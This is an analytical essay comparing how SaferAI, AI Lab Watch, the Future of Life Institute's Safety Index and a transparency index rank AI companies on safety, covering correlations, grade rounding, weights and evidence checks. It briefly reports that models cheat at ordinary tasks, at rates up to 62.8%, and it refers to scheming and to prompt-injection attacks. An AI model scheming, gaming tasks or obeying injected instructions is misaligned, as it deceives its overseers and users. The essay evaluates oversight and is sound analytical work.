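The scores are low partly because SaferAI compares a young industry with old ones. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the leaders could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

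G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third, but SaferAI helped write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone can check whether G42 was scored leniently. G42's rank still deserves more caution than the other companies' ranks.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a framework from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its rankings in July 2026, so other scores may also have changed since the paper.

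### AI Lab Watch and its closure

On AI Lab Watch (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman scored seven companies in seven categories. Risk assessment counted for 27% of the overall score, preventing scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) for 21%, and boosting safety research for 14%. Preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security (protection against the most capable government hackers) counted for 12% each, sharing information about risks for 8%, and planning for 6%.

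Stein-Perlman weighted each category by how much it matters for safety and how much outsiders can learn from the evidence on it. A low weight could therefore mean that a category matters little or that outsiders can learn little about it.

On 13 July 2025, Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Anthropic scored 44% on risk assessment, which had 27% of the weight and so added 11.9 points to its total. It scored 68% on safety research, which had 14% of the weight and added 9.5 points. The other five categories had 59% of the weight but added about six points. No company scored above 8% on scheming or 5% on extreme security.

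These were close to the site's final scores. In the five categories for which later figures survive, no company's score moved by more than five points. In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced, without giving a reason, that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or hand it to someone else.

Stein-Perlman had doubts about the numbers well before he stopped. Introducing the final version of the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, and he answered that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute. Another asked what a score of 37% or 100% would mean, and got no answer. The same question applies to SaferAI's percentages. Anthropic's 34% there and its 27% on AI Lab Watch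 measure distance from different ideals, so only the order of the companies can be compared across raters.

### The rankings side by side

The table includes every company that at least two of the three current ratings cover. The number in brackets is the company's rank among the five that appear in all three.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) |
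|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1) | 34% (1) | 46 (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2) | 33% (2) | 35 (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3) | 20% (4) | 41 (2) |
| Meta | 1.32 (4) | 21% (3) | 31 (4) |
| xAI | 0.65 (5) | 16% (5) | 14 (5) |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 18 |
| Amazon | – | 18% | 39 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. To calculate it, take the difference d between each company's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. With n companies, the correlation is

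1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For five companies, n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120.

| Pair of ratings | d² for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Σd² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 − 12/120 = 0.90 |
| AI Safety Index and Transparency Index | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 − 12/120 = 0.90 |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 0, 1, 4, 1, 0 | 6 | 1 − 36/120 = 0.70 |

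Two pairs of ratings share more than five companies, and both correlations fall when the extra companies are included. The AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index share eight. Ranking these again gives a Σd² of 18 and a correlation of 1 − 108/504, or 0.79. SaferAI and the Transparency Index share six, because both also cover Amazon. This gives a Σd² of 16 and a correlation of 1 − 96/210, or 0.54.

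### What five companies can prove

A correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because five companies can be ranked in only 120 different orders. Five of those orders would match a given ranking at 0.90 or better, so a random order would do that well about 4% of the time. It would reach 0.70 or better about 12% of the time. The raters are probably doing better than chance, but that is a very low standard.

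Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic and xAI, the two ends of the list. Without them, the correlation between SaferAI's ratings and the Transparency Index is −0.5 for the remaining three companies. Three companies are too few to show that the ratings conflict, and the result doesn't show that they agree about the middle of the list either.

Small differences in score also have large effects on these correlations. Google DeepMind would have passed Meta if SaferAI had given it two more points. SaferAI's correlation with the AI Safety Index would then have risen from 0.90 to 1, and its correlation with the Transparency Index from 0.70 to 0.90. Wan and colleagues sort the companies on the Transparency Index into three groups by score. All of the five shared companies except xAI are in the middle group, so only fairly small gaps in score separate those four.

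### Why Google DeepMind moves the most

Of the five companies covered by all three ratings, Google DeepMind's rank varies the most. It places second on the Transparency Index, third on the AI Safety Index and fourth with SaferAI.

SaferAI marks the company down for what its framework leaves undecided. The company covers more kinds of risk than its rivals, but Stelling and colleagues found that it relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Its 12% for governance is the third-lowest score of the 12 companies. Meta, which is just ahead of it, describes specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe and gives more detail on how it will monitor models after release.

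Raters who look beyond the framework reach a different view. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 29% for risk assessment and 56% for safety research, while Meta got 1% and 28%. Google DeepMind seems to do more safety work than its framework commits it to, and Meta's framework looks better than its record did in mid-2025. SaferAI is more useful for judging which company's promises could be enforced, and AI Lab Watch is more useful for judging which company had done more testing.

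Google DeepMind ranked second for transparency even though OpenAI earned more than twice as many points for risks and safeguards. Google DeepMind placed higher than OpenAI because it disclosed more about other subjects.

Among the eight companies that both indexes rate, DeepSeek moves even further, from seventh in the AI Safety Index to fourth in the Transparency Index. DeepSeek gets credit in the Transparency Index for publishing details of its model and computing power, which count for little or nothing in the AI Safety Index.

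### Three sources of disagreement

Investors have long faced similar disagreement among environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score companies on matters such as pollution and working conditions. The economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.92 for credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's.

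To find out why, the economists sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, so that they could see where two agencies were judging the same thing. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave each category by looking for the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. With those weights they could split the gap between two agencies' ratings of a company into three parts:

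- Scope is disagreement over which subjects to include. One agency might count lobbying while another ignores it.
- Measurement is the use of different indicators for the same subject. One agency might judge working conditions by staff turnover and another by lawsuits from employees.
- Weight is disagreement over how much each subject should count.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The economists also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. Part of the disagreement over measurement may therefore come from an agency's general opinion of a company.

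All three sources of disagreement also appear in AI ratings. Scope is the easiest to see, because the Transparency Index covers energy use and copyright as well as safety. Ranking the five shared companies only by its ten points for risks and safeguards would raise its correlation with the AI Safety Index from 0.90 to about 0.97, and with SaferAI from 0.70 to about 0.87. These increases are consistent with scope causing much of the disagreement, but five companies are too few to be sure.

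The raters also assessed different generations of products. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the Transparency Index scored OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The latest AI Safety Index used evidence about GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A company may rank differently on the two indexes simply because it changed in the meantime.

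Two raters can measure different things under almost the same heading. AI Lab Watch scored xAI above Google DeepMind for sharing information about risks, 28% to 13%, but the AI Safety Index gave xAI a D and Google DeepMind a B- in its Information Sharing domain. AI Lab Watch looked for information on incidents, risks and capabilities, while the AI Safety Index also counts signatures on voluntary commitments and positions on regulation. The scores are about a year apart, so some of the difference could come from real changes at the companies.

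Weights matter mainly when companies are nearly tied. If SaferAI raised risk treatment from a quarter of the score to a third and split the rest equally among the other three dimensions, Google DeepMind would move just ahead of Meta. No weighting could put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, which scores higher on all four dimensions.

### Where the comparison with ESG ratings fails

Applying the split of 56, 38 and 6% to AI ratings would be a mistake. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon had more than 900 companies that all six agencies rated, enough to estimate each agency's weights. With five companies, countless sets of weights would reproduce SaferAI's overall scores equally well. SaferAI does publish its weights, but the AI Safety Index has no fixed weights within a domain.

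Unlike SaferAI and the Transparency Index, ESG agencies claim to measure roughly the same thing, so disagreement between them suggests that at least one is wrong. Stelling and colleagues argue that their ratings complement the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch rather than contradict them, because each measures a different part of safety. That is a fair defence of the ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind, but it also means that the ratings can't confirm each other when they agree.

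The five AI companies include one clear leader and one clear laggard, which almost any sensible method would identify. The ESG figures come from hundreds of companies, many with similar records. Correlations of 0.90 between AI ratings therefore don't mean that AI raters agree better than ESG agencies do.

### Raters that share evidence

Agreement is most convincing when raters work independently. Suppose two raters each misjudge one company in five. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong about only one company in 25. If both rely on the same faulty summary, they will both be wrong about one in five, and readers may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

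The AI Safety Index isn't fully independent of the other two safety ratings. Its Safety Frameworks domain borrows SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its Existential Safety domain includes AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' safety research. The Institute added newer papers and companies that the website had not covered. SaferAI has also drawn on AI Lab Watch, which Stelling and colleagues cite for the observation that the hacking ability of xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the limits in the company's draft framework.

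The agreement between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI doesn't depend on the two domains that use borrowed evidence. Averaging the Index's published letter grades in the other four domains gives Anthropic 2.8, OpenAI and Google DeepMind about 2.2 each (OpenAI is slightly ahead), Meta 1.2 and xAI 0.4. The order of the five companies and the correlation of 0.90 with SaferAI are unchanged.

The ratings are still linked less directly through shared sources, and removing domains can't correct for that. All three raters read the frameworks. SaferAI reads nothing else, while the Institute and AI Lab Watch also read the same system cards and research papers. A company that describes its precautions well but carries them out badly could mislead all three.

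## What is lost when scores become letters

The Future of Life Institute's letter grades are easier to remember than the scores behind them, but they don't always reflect how much a score has changed. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, and its grade dropped from a C+ to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at a C.

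The recalculations below start from the Institute's published scores and grades, but the Institute didn't make them.

### Rounding down

The Institute doesn't say how it grades a score that falls between two letter values, such as 2.3 (C+) and 2.7 (B-). All 24 overall grades in the last three editions fit the rule that a company gets the highest letter whose value its score has reached. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B-, so Anthropic gets a C+.

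Choosing the letter with the nearest value instead would change 13 of the 24 grades, including six of the nine in the latest edition.

| Company | Score, July 2026 | Published grade | Grade with the nearest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
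| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

With the same evidence and reviewers, the top grade would be a B- and only Mistral would fail. eWeek's August headline that no major lab had beaten a C+ would have been wrong.

Rounding down is normal for exam marks, and neither rule is the correct one. But rounding down has an odd effect when the scores are averages of letters. If reviewers split between two neighbouring letters, the company always gets the lower one, even if only one reviewer chose it. For example, if three reviewers give a company a B- and a fourth gives it a C+, the average is (3 × 2.7 + 2.3) ÷ 4 = 2.6, which is a C+. If three give it a D- and one gives it an F, the average is 0.53 and the company fails, although three of the four thought it should pass.

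The Institute seems to round the domain grades down too. Meta's six domain letters average 1.05, but its overall score is 1.32. If the Institute rounded each domain score to the nearest letter, Meta's overall score could be no higher than about 1.26. Z.ai's overall score is also too high for rounding to the nearest letter. For all nine companies, averaging the published letters gives less than the official score, by about 0.2 points on average. Averaging also puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, the reverse of the official order, so readers can't reproduce the ranking from the letters.

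The Institute has made slips with its own letter grades. It calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ in one passage, and it writes in both the two-page summary and the full report that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety. That is true, because the best grade there is a D+, but most readers will take it to mean that some company got a C-. Each slip is one step on the scale, as large as OpenAI's drop since December.

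### One reviewer's opinion

If a domain has four reviewers and one changes a grade by a full letter, the domain score moves by a quarter of a point. The domain counts for a sixth of the total, so the overall score moves by 1/(4 × 6), or about 0.04. OpenAI's overall score fell by less than that between the two editions.

The same change could also alter the overall grade of any of the top four companies. It would raise Anthropic to 2.70 and a B-, and OpenAI to 2.32 and a C+. In the other direction, it would lower Google DeepMind to 1.97 and a C-, and Meta to 1.28 and a D. Google DeepMind's grade is the most fragile, since a single reviewer moving from a C to a C- in one domain would probably take its score just below 2.0. One such change would not alter the grade of any of the bottom five companies, though it would bring xAI within 0.01 of a pass.

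If all seven reviewers graded every domain, one reviewer raising one grade by a full letter would add only 0.02 to OpenAI's score, but that would still be enough to lift it back to a C+.

The panel also changed between editions. The Institute's December report lists two reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley, who weren't on the July panel. If they were slightly more lenient than the others, their departure alone could have removed the plus from OpenAI's grade.

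The history of OpenAI's grades is misleading for the same reason. In the last three editions it received a C, a C+ and a C, as if it had improved and then slipped all the way back. Its scores were 2.10, 2.31 and 2.28, so it kept most of what it had gained. (The Institute changed some indicators between the first two of these editions, so even the scores are only roughly comparable.)

Larger changes are much harder to attribute to one reviewer's opinion. xAI's score fell by 0.52 points between December and July. With four reviewers in each domain, 13 of its 24 grades would have to drop a full letter to produce that fall. Yet the Institute's table shows the same downward arrow for OpenAI and xAI.

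### Changing the weights

The six domains count equally. A reader might reasonably prefer other weights, but they would hardly change the ranking of the top four companies. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's in every domain, so no weighting could put Meta third.

Two labs with the same letter grade can have different scores, so weighting the domains differently could change their overall order. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, where both it and Anthropic have a C+. Two scores that round down to a C+ can't differ by more than 0.4. Even with a 0.4 lead there, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic overall only if Risk Assessment counted for more than about 57% of the total, with the other domains sharing the rest equally.

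Further down the ranking, the order depends on the weights. The table converts the published letter grades to numbers, because the Institute doesn't publish numerical scores for the domains.

| Company | All six domains | Without Current Harms | Only Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.10 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
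| Meta | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Leaving out Current Harms moves xAI from seventh place to fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Reducing the weight of Current Harms from 16.7% of the total to below about 10.5% is enough for xAI to pass Z.ai.

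This result is uncertain because each letter covers a range of scores. Calculated from the official totals, xAI's true average without Current Harms lies between 0.64 and 0.78, and Z.ai's between 0.66 and 0.72. xAI is sure to come out ahead only if its Current Harms score was below about 0.3. It may well have been, given how harshly reviewers wrote about Grok's sexualised images of children.

A reader who cares only about catastrophes could defend leaving out Current Harms, but a parent couldn't. xAI has published a safety framework and the two Chinese companies haven't, but their products did better than xAI's on present-day harms. Which of them is safer depends on the danger the reader has in mind, and graders who give a single letter have to decide in advance how to weigh those dangers.

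### Averages and minimum scores

Averaging lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. Anthropic has a B+ for Information Sharing and a D+ for Existential Safety. These average to 2.3, a C+, though Anthropic did not receive a C+ in either domain.

A bad result in Existential Safety can have little effect on a company's overall grade. Anthropic scored below 1.7 in that domain, so a unanimous F would have lowered its overall score by at most 0.28 points, to about 2.38, which is still a C+ and still first place. A company with straight As in the other five domains and an F in Existential Safety would average 3.33, a B+.

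Raising Information Sharing from a C to a B+ also exactly offsets a fall from a D+ to an F in Existential Safety. A company can achieve much of that improvement by publishing documents and signing codes, but better disclosure doesn't make up for having no plan for existential safety.

Under a minimum-score rule, a company's overall grade would be its lowest domain grade, so more disclosure could not make up for a weak grade in another domain. Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

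The rule has serious drawbacks, though. Existential Safety is the lowest domain, or tied for lowest, at all nine companies, so it would decide every grade and the other five domains would have no effect. Meta's grade would no longer reflect its improvement since December. If one reviewer changed a grade by a full letter, the company's score would move by 0.25 instead of 0.04, six times as much. And since nobody yet knows how to control AI much more capable than people, the grade would partly measure the state of the science. The reviewers might answer that companies don't have to build such systems before the science is ready.

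As a milder version, the Institute could keep the average but cap each company's overall grade at one full letter above its lowest domain grade. In July this would have changed only one result, lowering Meta from a D+ to a D. But it would prevent high grades in other domains from hiding a future total failure in one. The invented company with five As and an F would fall from a B+ to a D.

### First place and safety

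Krishan began his article on the July results by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts", although his headline put "safest" in quotation marks. The experts had given Anthropic the highest grade for its practices. The Institute itself said that even the strongest performers remain far from adequate. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, noting that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

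A letter shows a lab's absolute standing better than a rank does, because a C+ sounds mediocre however the other labs score. Axios could tell readers in one sentence that Anthropic had come first and had received "only a C+ overall".

Still, the letters are only loosely tied to any absolute level of safety, and none corresponds to a probability of harm. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, applied a much stricter standard in a comment the Institute published with the December edition. He asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with the standard for nuclear reactors. He complained that they instead admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three.

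The companies may not mean a one-in-ten risk every year, but the same risk spread over a century is still about one in a thousand a year, or 100,000 times Russell's limit. By that standard, a C+ is generous, and the gap between first and last place looks unimportant.

### The case for letters

Most people learned at school what a C means, but a score of 2.28 out of 4.3 needs explaining. Since the Institute relies on reputational pressure, a grade the public understands at once is worth some loss of detail. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) described the December edition as a report card that tech companies wouldn't want to stick on the fridge, a comparison that depends on letter grades.

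The same article also shows the drawback of letter grades. According to its headline, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned "some of the worst grades possible on an existential safety index". All three did get an F in the Existential Safety domain, but each got a D overall, and the Index covers much more than existential safety.

Letters also avoid the false precision of reporting a handful of people's opinions to two decimal places. Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 are practically the same result, so giving both a D- is more honest than ranking one above the other. But when two scores this close fall on either side of a grade boundary, the different letters exaggerate the difference.

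### England's school grades

England has dropped a grading system with similar faults. Its schools inspectorate, Ofsted, used to rate each state school overall as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. The government ended these headline grades in September 2024. In the press release *Single headline Ofsted grades scrapped in landmark school reform*, Education Secretary Bridget Phillipson called them "low information for parents and high stakes for schools".

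The change followed the death of Ruth Perry, a head teacher who killed herself after Ofsted downgraded her primary school from outstanding to inadequate. The Week's *Why have Ofsted scrapped one-word school ratings?* reports that the school was downgraded over safeguarding (protecting children from harm), and that an inquest found the inspection process had contributed to her death. One area of concern took the school from the top grade to the bottom, much as a minimum-score rule would. Safeguarding may be important enough to justify that, but a parent who read only the word "inadequate" couldn't tell whether the teaching was bad too.

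Tes' *DfE scraps Ofsted single-word school inspection grades* reported that 38% of parents and 29% of professionals supported single-word judgements when Ofsted asked them. The government said 77% of parents supported the replacement, a report card covering several areas. Ofsted found that parents still wanted clear grades, but for each area it inspects. The AI Safety Index already publishes roughly this for its six domains.

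Education Hub's *Removal of Ofsted single word judgements* (2024), a post on the education department's blog, promised that the report cards would start in September 2025. Until then, schools received four separate grades. The government also kept a minimum standard. According to AOL's *Ofsted single-word school ratings to be scrapped immediately*, schools that would have been inadequate under the old system could still face new management, while those with repeated "requires improvement" judgements would get help from a stronger school instead.

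These surveys measured what people preferred, not whether report cards help parents choose better schools or help schools improve faster. A head teacher could lose her job over a bad headline grade, while an F from the Future of Life Institute carries no legal penalty and is meant to embarrass companies. Phillipson's "high stakes" complaint is therefore weaker for AI companies, but the "low information" complaint applies to them at least as well, because a frontier developer's work is more varied than a primary school's.

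### Ranges, profiles and minimum standards

A scorecard could publish a range instead of a single grade. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain and their grades typically differ from the average by half a letter, or 0.5 points. The uncertainty in a domain score is then 0.5 ÷ √4, or 0.25. For the average of six domains it is 0.25 ÷ √6, or about 0.10, so a 95% range extends about 0.2 points either way.

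Under those invented assumptions, Anthropic's grade would be "C+ or B-", OpenAI's "C or C+" and Google DeepMind's "C- or C". Meta would be clearly behind all three. Only DeepSeek and Mistral would still get a single letter, an F. OpenAI's drop in July wouldn't have been news, because its ranges in the two editions would have been almost identical.

The range would be too narrow if the same strict reviewers graded several domains, since their strictness wouldn't average out. It would also exaggerate the doubt about how the companies rank, since a strict reviewer marks down every company. The Institute could calculate proper ranges from the grades it holds and publish them without revealing who gave which grade. But ranges make poor headlines, and they cover only disagreement between reviewers, so if the whole panel relied on the same misleading document, its range would be narrow and wrong.

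A profile gives a separate result for each area and no total. Gray Swan's tracker works this way, and the results Whitehead reported would be hard to combine sensibly. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Another Google DeepMind model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a rate of 62.8% on the test of cheating at ordinary tasks. A business needs the prompt injection result if its agent reads strangers' e-mails and the cheating result if its agent writes software.

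Profiles leave readers to weigh the domains themselves, and some will do it badly. A company can advertise its best domain and ignore the rest. Journalists may also create their own total by counting how many domains a company leads.

The third option, a list of pass-or-fail minimums, suits officials best because it resembles a legal requirement. The Institute's evidence is already enough to settle several pass-or-fail questions.

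| Possible minimum | Companies that met it by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has published a safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Has published a whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Has run a human uplift trial on its current flagship model | None |
| Has had independent experts review its own safety evaluations | None recorded |

No company passes all four, and a reader can see why without knowing a scale or rounding rule. The list also shows each company what to do next, which a grade of C doesn't.

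Weak policies can pass a loosely worded minimum. xAI passes the first test, although the reviewers considered its framework's thresholds "effectively non-binding". A stricter test would require the framework to name a person who can stop a release. Minimums also give no credit for exceeding them. Anthropic and OpenAI get identical results in the table, although Anthropic's overall score is 0.38 points higher.

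The Institute could combine these formats by listing a few minimums first, then the six domain grades with ranges. It would have to drop the overall letter grade and would probably get less publicity. Reporters would still have plenty to report, since 18 of the 54 domain grades in July were Fs.

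## Whether the evidence behind a grade can be checked

Ranges and minimum standards would still depend on what raters know about a company, and most of that comes from the company itself. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation, given the stakes. The limitation weakens a grade less where an outsider could catch a mistake.

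### From a practice to a published grade

OpenAI's survey answer about paying its outside testers shows the steps.

| Step | In this example | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The practice | OpenAI pays a tester | OpenAI and that tester |
| The company's claim | OpenAI says payment never depends on the result | Each tester, for its own contract |
| The rater's summary | Staff copy the answer into a grading sheet | Any reader, against the published survey |
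| The reviewer's judgement | An expert gives OpenAI a grade for Risk Assessment | The expert and the Institute |
| The published average | OpenAI gets a C+ | The Institute |

Outsiders can properly check only the middle step, which is whether the grading sheets quote the survey answers accurately. They can do this because the Institute publishes the answers in full and highlights them in the sheets. But this check would not show whether the answers are true.

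Published evidence also lets readers notice omissions. The Institute's sheet on independent review of safety evaluations was empty for all nine companies. But METR's *Featured Research* page lists reviews of two Anthropic risk reports from March and May 2026, before the Institute stopped collecting evidence. The Institute may have left them out because it focuses on current flagship models. If it missed them, Anthropic's grade for Risk Assessment may be slightly too low.

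The May review also shows how much more an outsider can check with inside information. It covered Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company relied on an internal survey about how its models were used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, given its sample size and how the company framed the questions.

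The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of research ability. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public version. In an earlier review, in 2025, Anthropic supplied all the unpublished evidence, which METR said consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A reviewer who depends on the company for evidence can more easily find a flaw in its argument than discover a document it never mentioned.

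Some claims become easier to check over time. In the survey for the December 2025 edition, Anthropic answered the whistleblowing question under the option for companies with a non-public policy, and said it expected to share more soon (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Reviewers had only the company's word that a policy existed. By June 2026 Anthropic had published the policy, so reviewers could read its terms, though they still couldn't see whether employees trusted it.

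A scorecard could show these differences by marking each piece of evidence as a claim by the company, a published document or something an outsider has confirmed. The Institute already highlights survey answers, so this would be a small change.

### Silence about security

The Institute says it's difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and gives the security of model parameters as an example. A thief who copied the parameters would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards, but companies rarely disclose what they spend on preventing this. The Institute therefore doesn't assess this security, and looks instead at how companies test for cybersecurity risks from their models. A company could do well on those tests and still have a poorly guarded model.

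Raters who score security from public documents risk marking companies down for not publishing what they do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score companies on eight promises they had made to the White House in 2023. The average was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83%. A company that disclosed nothing about protecting its model parameters may have broken that promise or kept it without saying so.

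A developer's silence about how it protects its model parameters may be weak evidence that it protects them poorly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 developers protect their parameters well and 50 protect them poorly. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second publish some details, then 30 developers with good protection and 45 with poor protection publish nothing. A rater who fails all 75 would be wrong about 30 of them, or 40%.

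Detailed descriptions of defences help attackers, so companies shouldn't publish everything. An outside inspector could examine the defences privately and publish only whether they met a stated standard. The public would then have to trust the inspector, but would no longer be relying only on the company's word.

### Why individual grades are confidential

The Institute has good reasons to keep each reviewer's grades confidential. Professors of machine learning may need companies for access to models, research money and jobs for their students, and they could lose all of these if they publicly gave a company an F. Companies could also lobby a reviewer they knew to be strict. And reviewers who expect reporters to compare their grades may avoid giving any that stand out.

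The drawback is that readers can't calculate how far the reviewers differed. If four reviewers all give a company a C, its average is 2.0. If two give it an A (4.0) and two an F (0), the average is also 2.0. Both results appear as a C, although in the second case half the panel thinks the company is excellent and half thinks it has failed. The Institute quotes reviewers' comments, but without names or grades, so readers can't tell whether a harsh comment came with a D or a B.

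Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain would help. In a domain with three reviewers, readers could work out the third grade from the average, but they wouldn't know who gave which grade.

Other raters disclose more. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* prints the score for each indicator with the evidence for it. For example, it shows Anthropic's point for explaining how it acquires data alongside the passage from the Claude 4 system card that justified it. A reader who thinks the passage is too vague can dispute the score. Answers to yes-or-no questions are easier to check this way than one expert's overall judgement of six or ten indicators.

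### Who pays the outside testers

An outside test is only partly independent if the tester needs the developer's goodwill. The Institute's survey for the 2026 edition included two questions about each outside evaluator's relationship with the company, covering financial ties, governance ties and material commercial dependency. A fee is a financial tie, while an evaluator whose director sat on the developer's board would have a governance tie. An evaluator that earned most of its income from the developer would be commercially dependent on it. The Institute wanted to record every outside test and judge each test's independence separately.

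OpenAI's answer about payment is consistent with its public terms. OpenAI uses outside testers partly to guard against confirming its own beliefs. According to Stan Ventures, it pays them with money or subsidised computing power, and reviews their drafts to keep out confidential or risky information rather than to influence their conclusions.

A fixed fee removes the most obvious temptation, but a testing firm still has reason to hope for another contract. If it gets 60% of its income from one developer, a harsh report could cost it that income even though the fee for the report was guaranteed.

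METR avoids this by relying on donations and refusing payment for its evaluations. It still accepts access to models and free tokens, the units companies charge by when people use their models. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could withdraw both. So far, Anthropic has instead given METR much deeper access, five months after METR rejected its reasoning on automated research. That is encouraging, but it involves only one company and one evaluator.

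The Index's reviewers thought well of OpenAI's external testing, and the Institute credited the company with using a diverse set of testers. The Institute also praised Anthropic's commitment to third-party audits, but found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". It recommended that Google DeepMind and Meta establish some form of audit.

### The raters' own interests

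The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI as well as grading AI companies. Its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025), sent to more than 70,000 subscribers, presented the Index alongside news of New York's AI safety law and the results of the Institute's "Keep the Future Human" contest. Low grades support the Institute's argument that companies need regulating. Any resulting bias would probably lower all the grades, so it would affect the letter grades more than the ranking.

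A more specific concern is that two indicators give companies credit for endorsing the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the Institute organised, and for answering the Institute's own survey. In a press release, Cumming called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". The answers have public value, but a company could disclose the same facts on its own website and still lose credit for ignoring the survey.

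If a reviewer weighted all ten Information Sharing indicators equally, each could add at most 4.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points, to a company's overall score. The two together could add 0.14, too little to change the order of the top four companies, whose scores are at least 0.27 apart. But the survey indicator alone could have decided fifth place, because Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

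The Institute guards against bias mainly by having seven outside experts, rather than its own staff, award the grades. It chose them for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they used. These are substantial safeguards, and a company can point to any entry it thinks is unfair.

They do less to guard against a point of view that the panellists share. The Institute chose the panel and the indicators, and some panellists have taken public positions on the issues they grade. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Experts on these dangers tend to have opinions about them, so excluding everyone with a position would leave a less expert panel. The Institute could instead add a few experts who are sceptical of its views and see whether the grades change.

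SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company it rates, though it disclosed this and published its reasoning. Advising developers is useful, but a rater that does it should list its clients and funders next to its scores.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Such evaluators could examine a company's practices directly, while scorecard publishers have only the company's claims. According to Zvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, giving evaluators this access is the only part of the company's plan for slowing AI development that it will carry out without its rivals.

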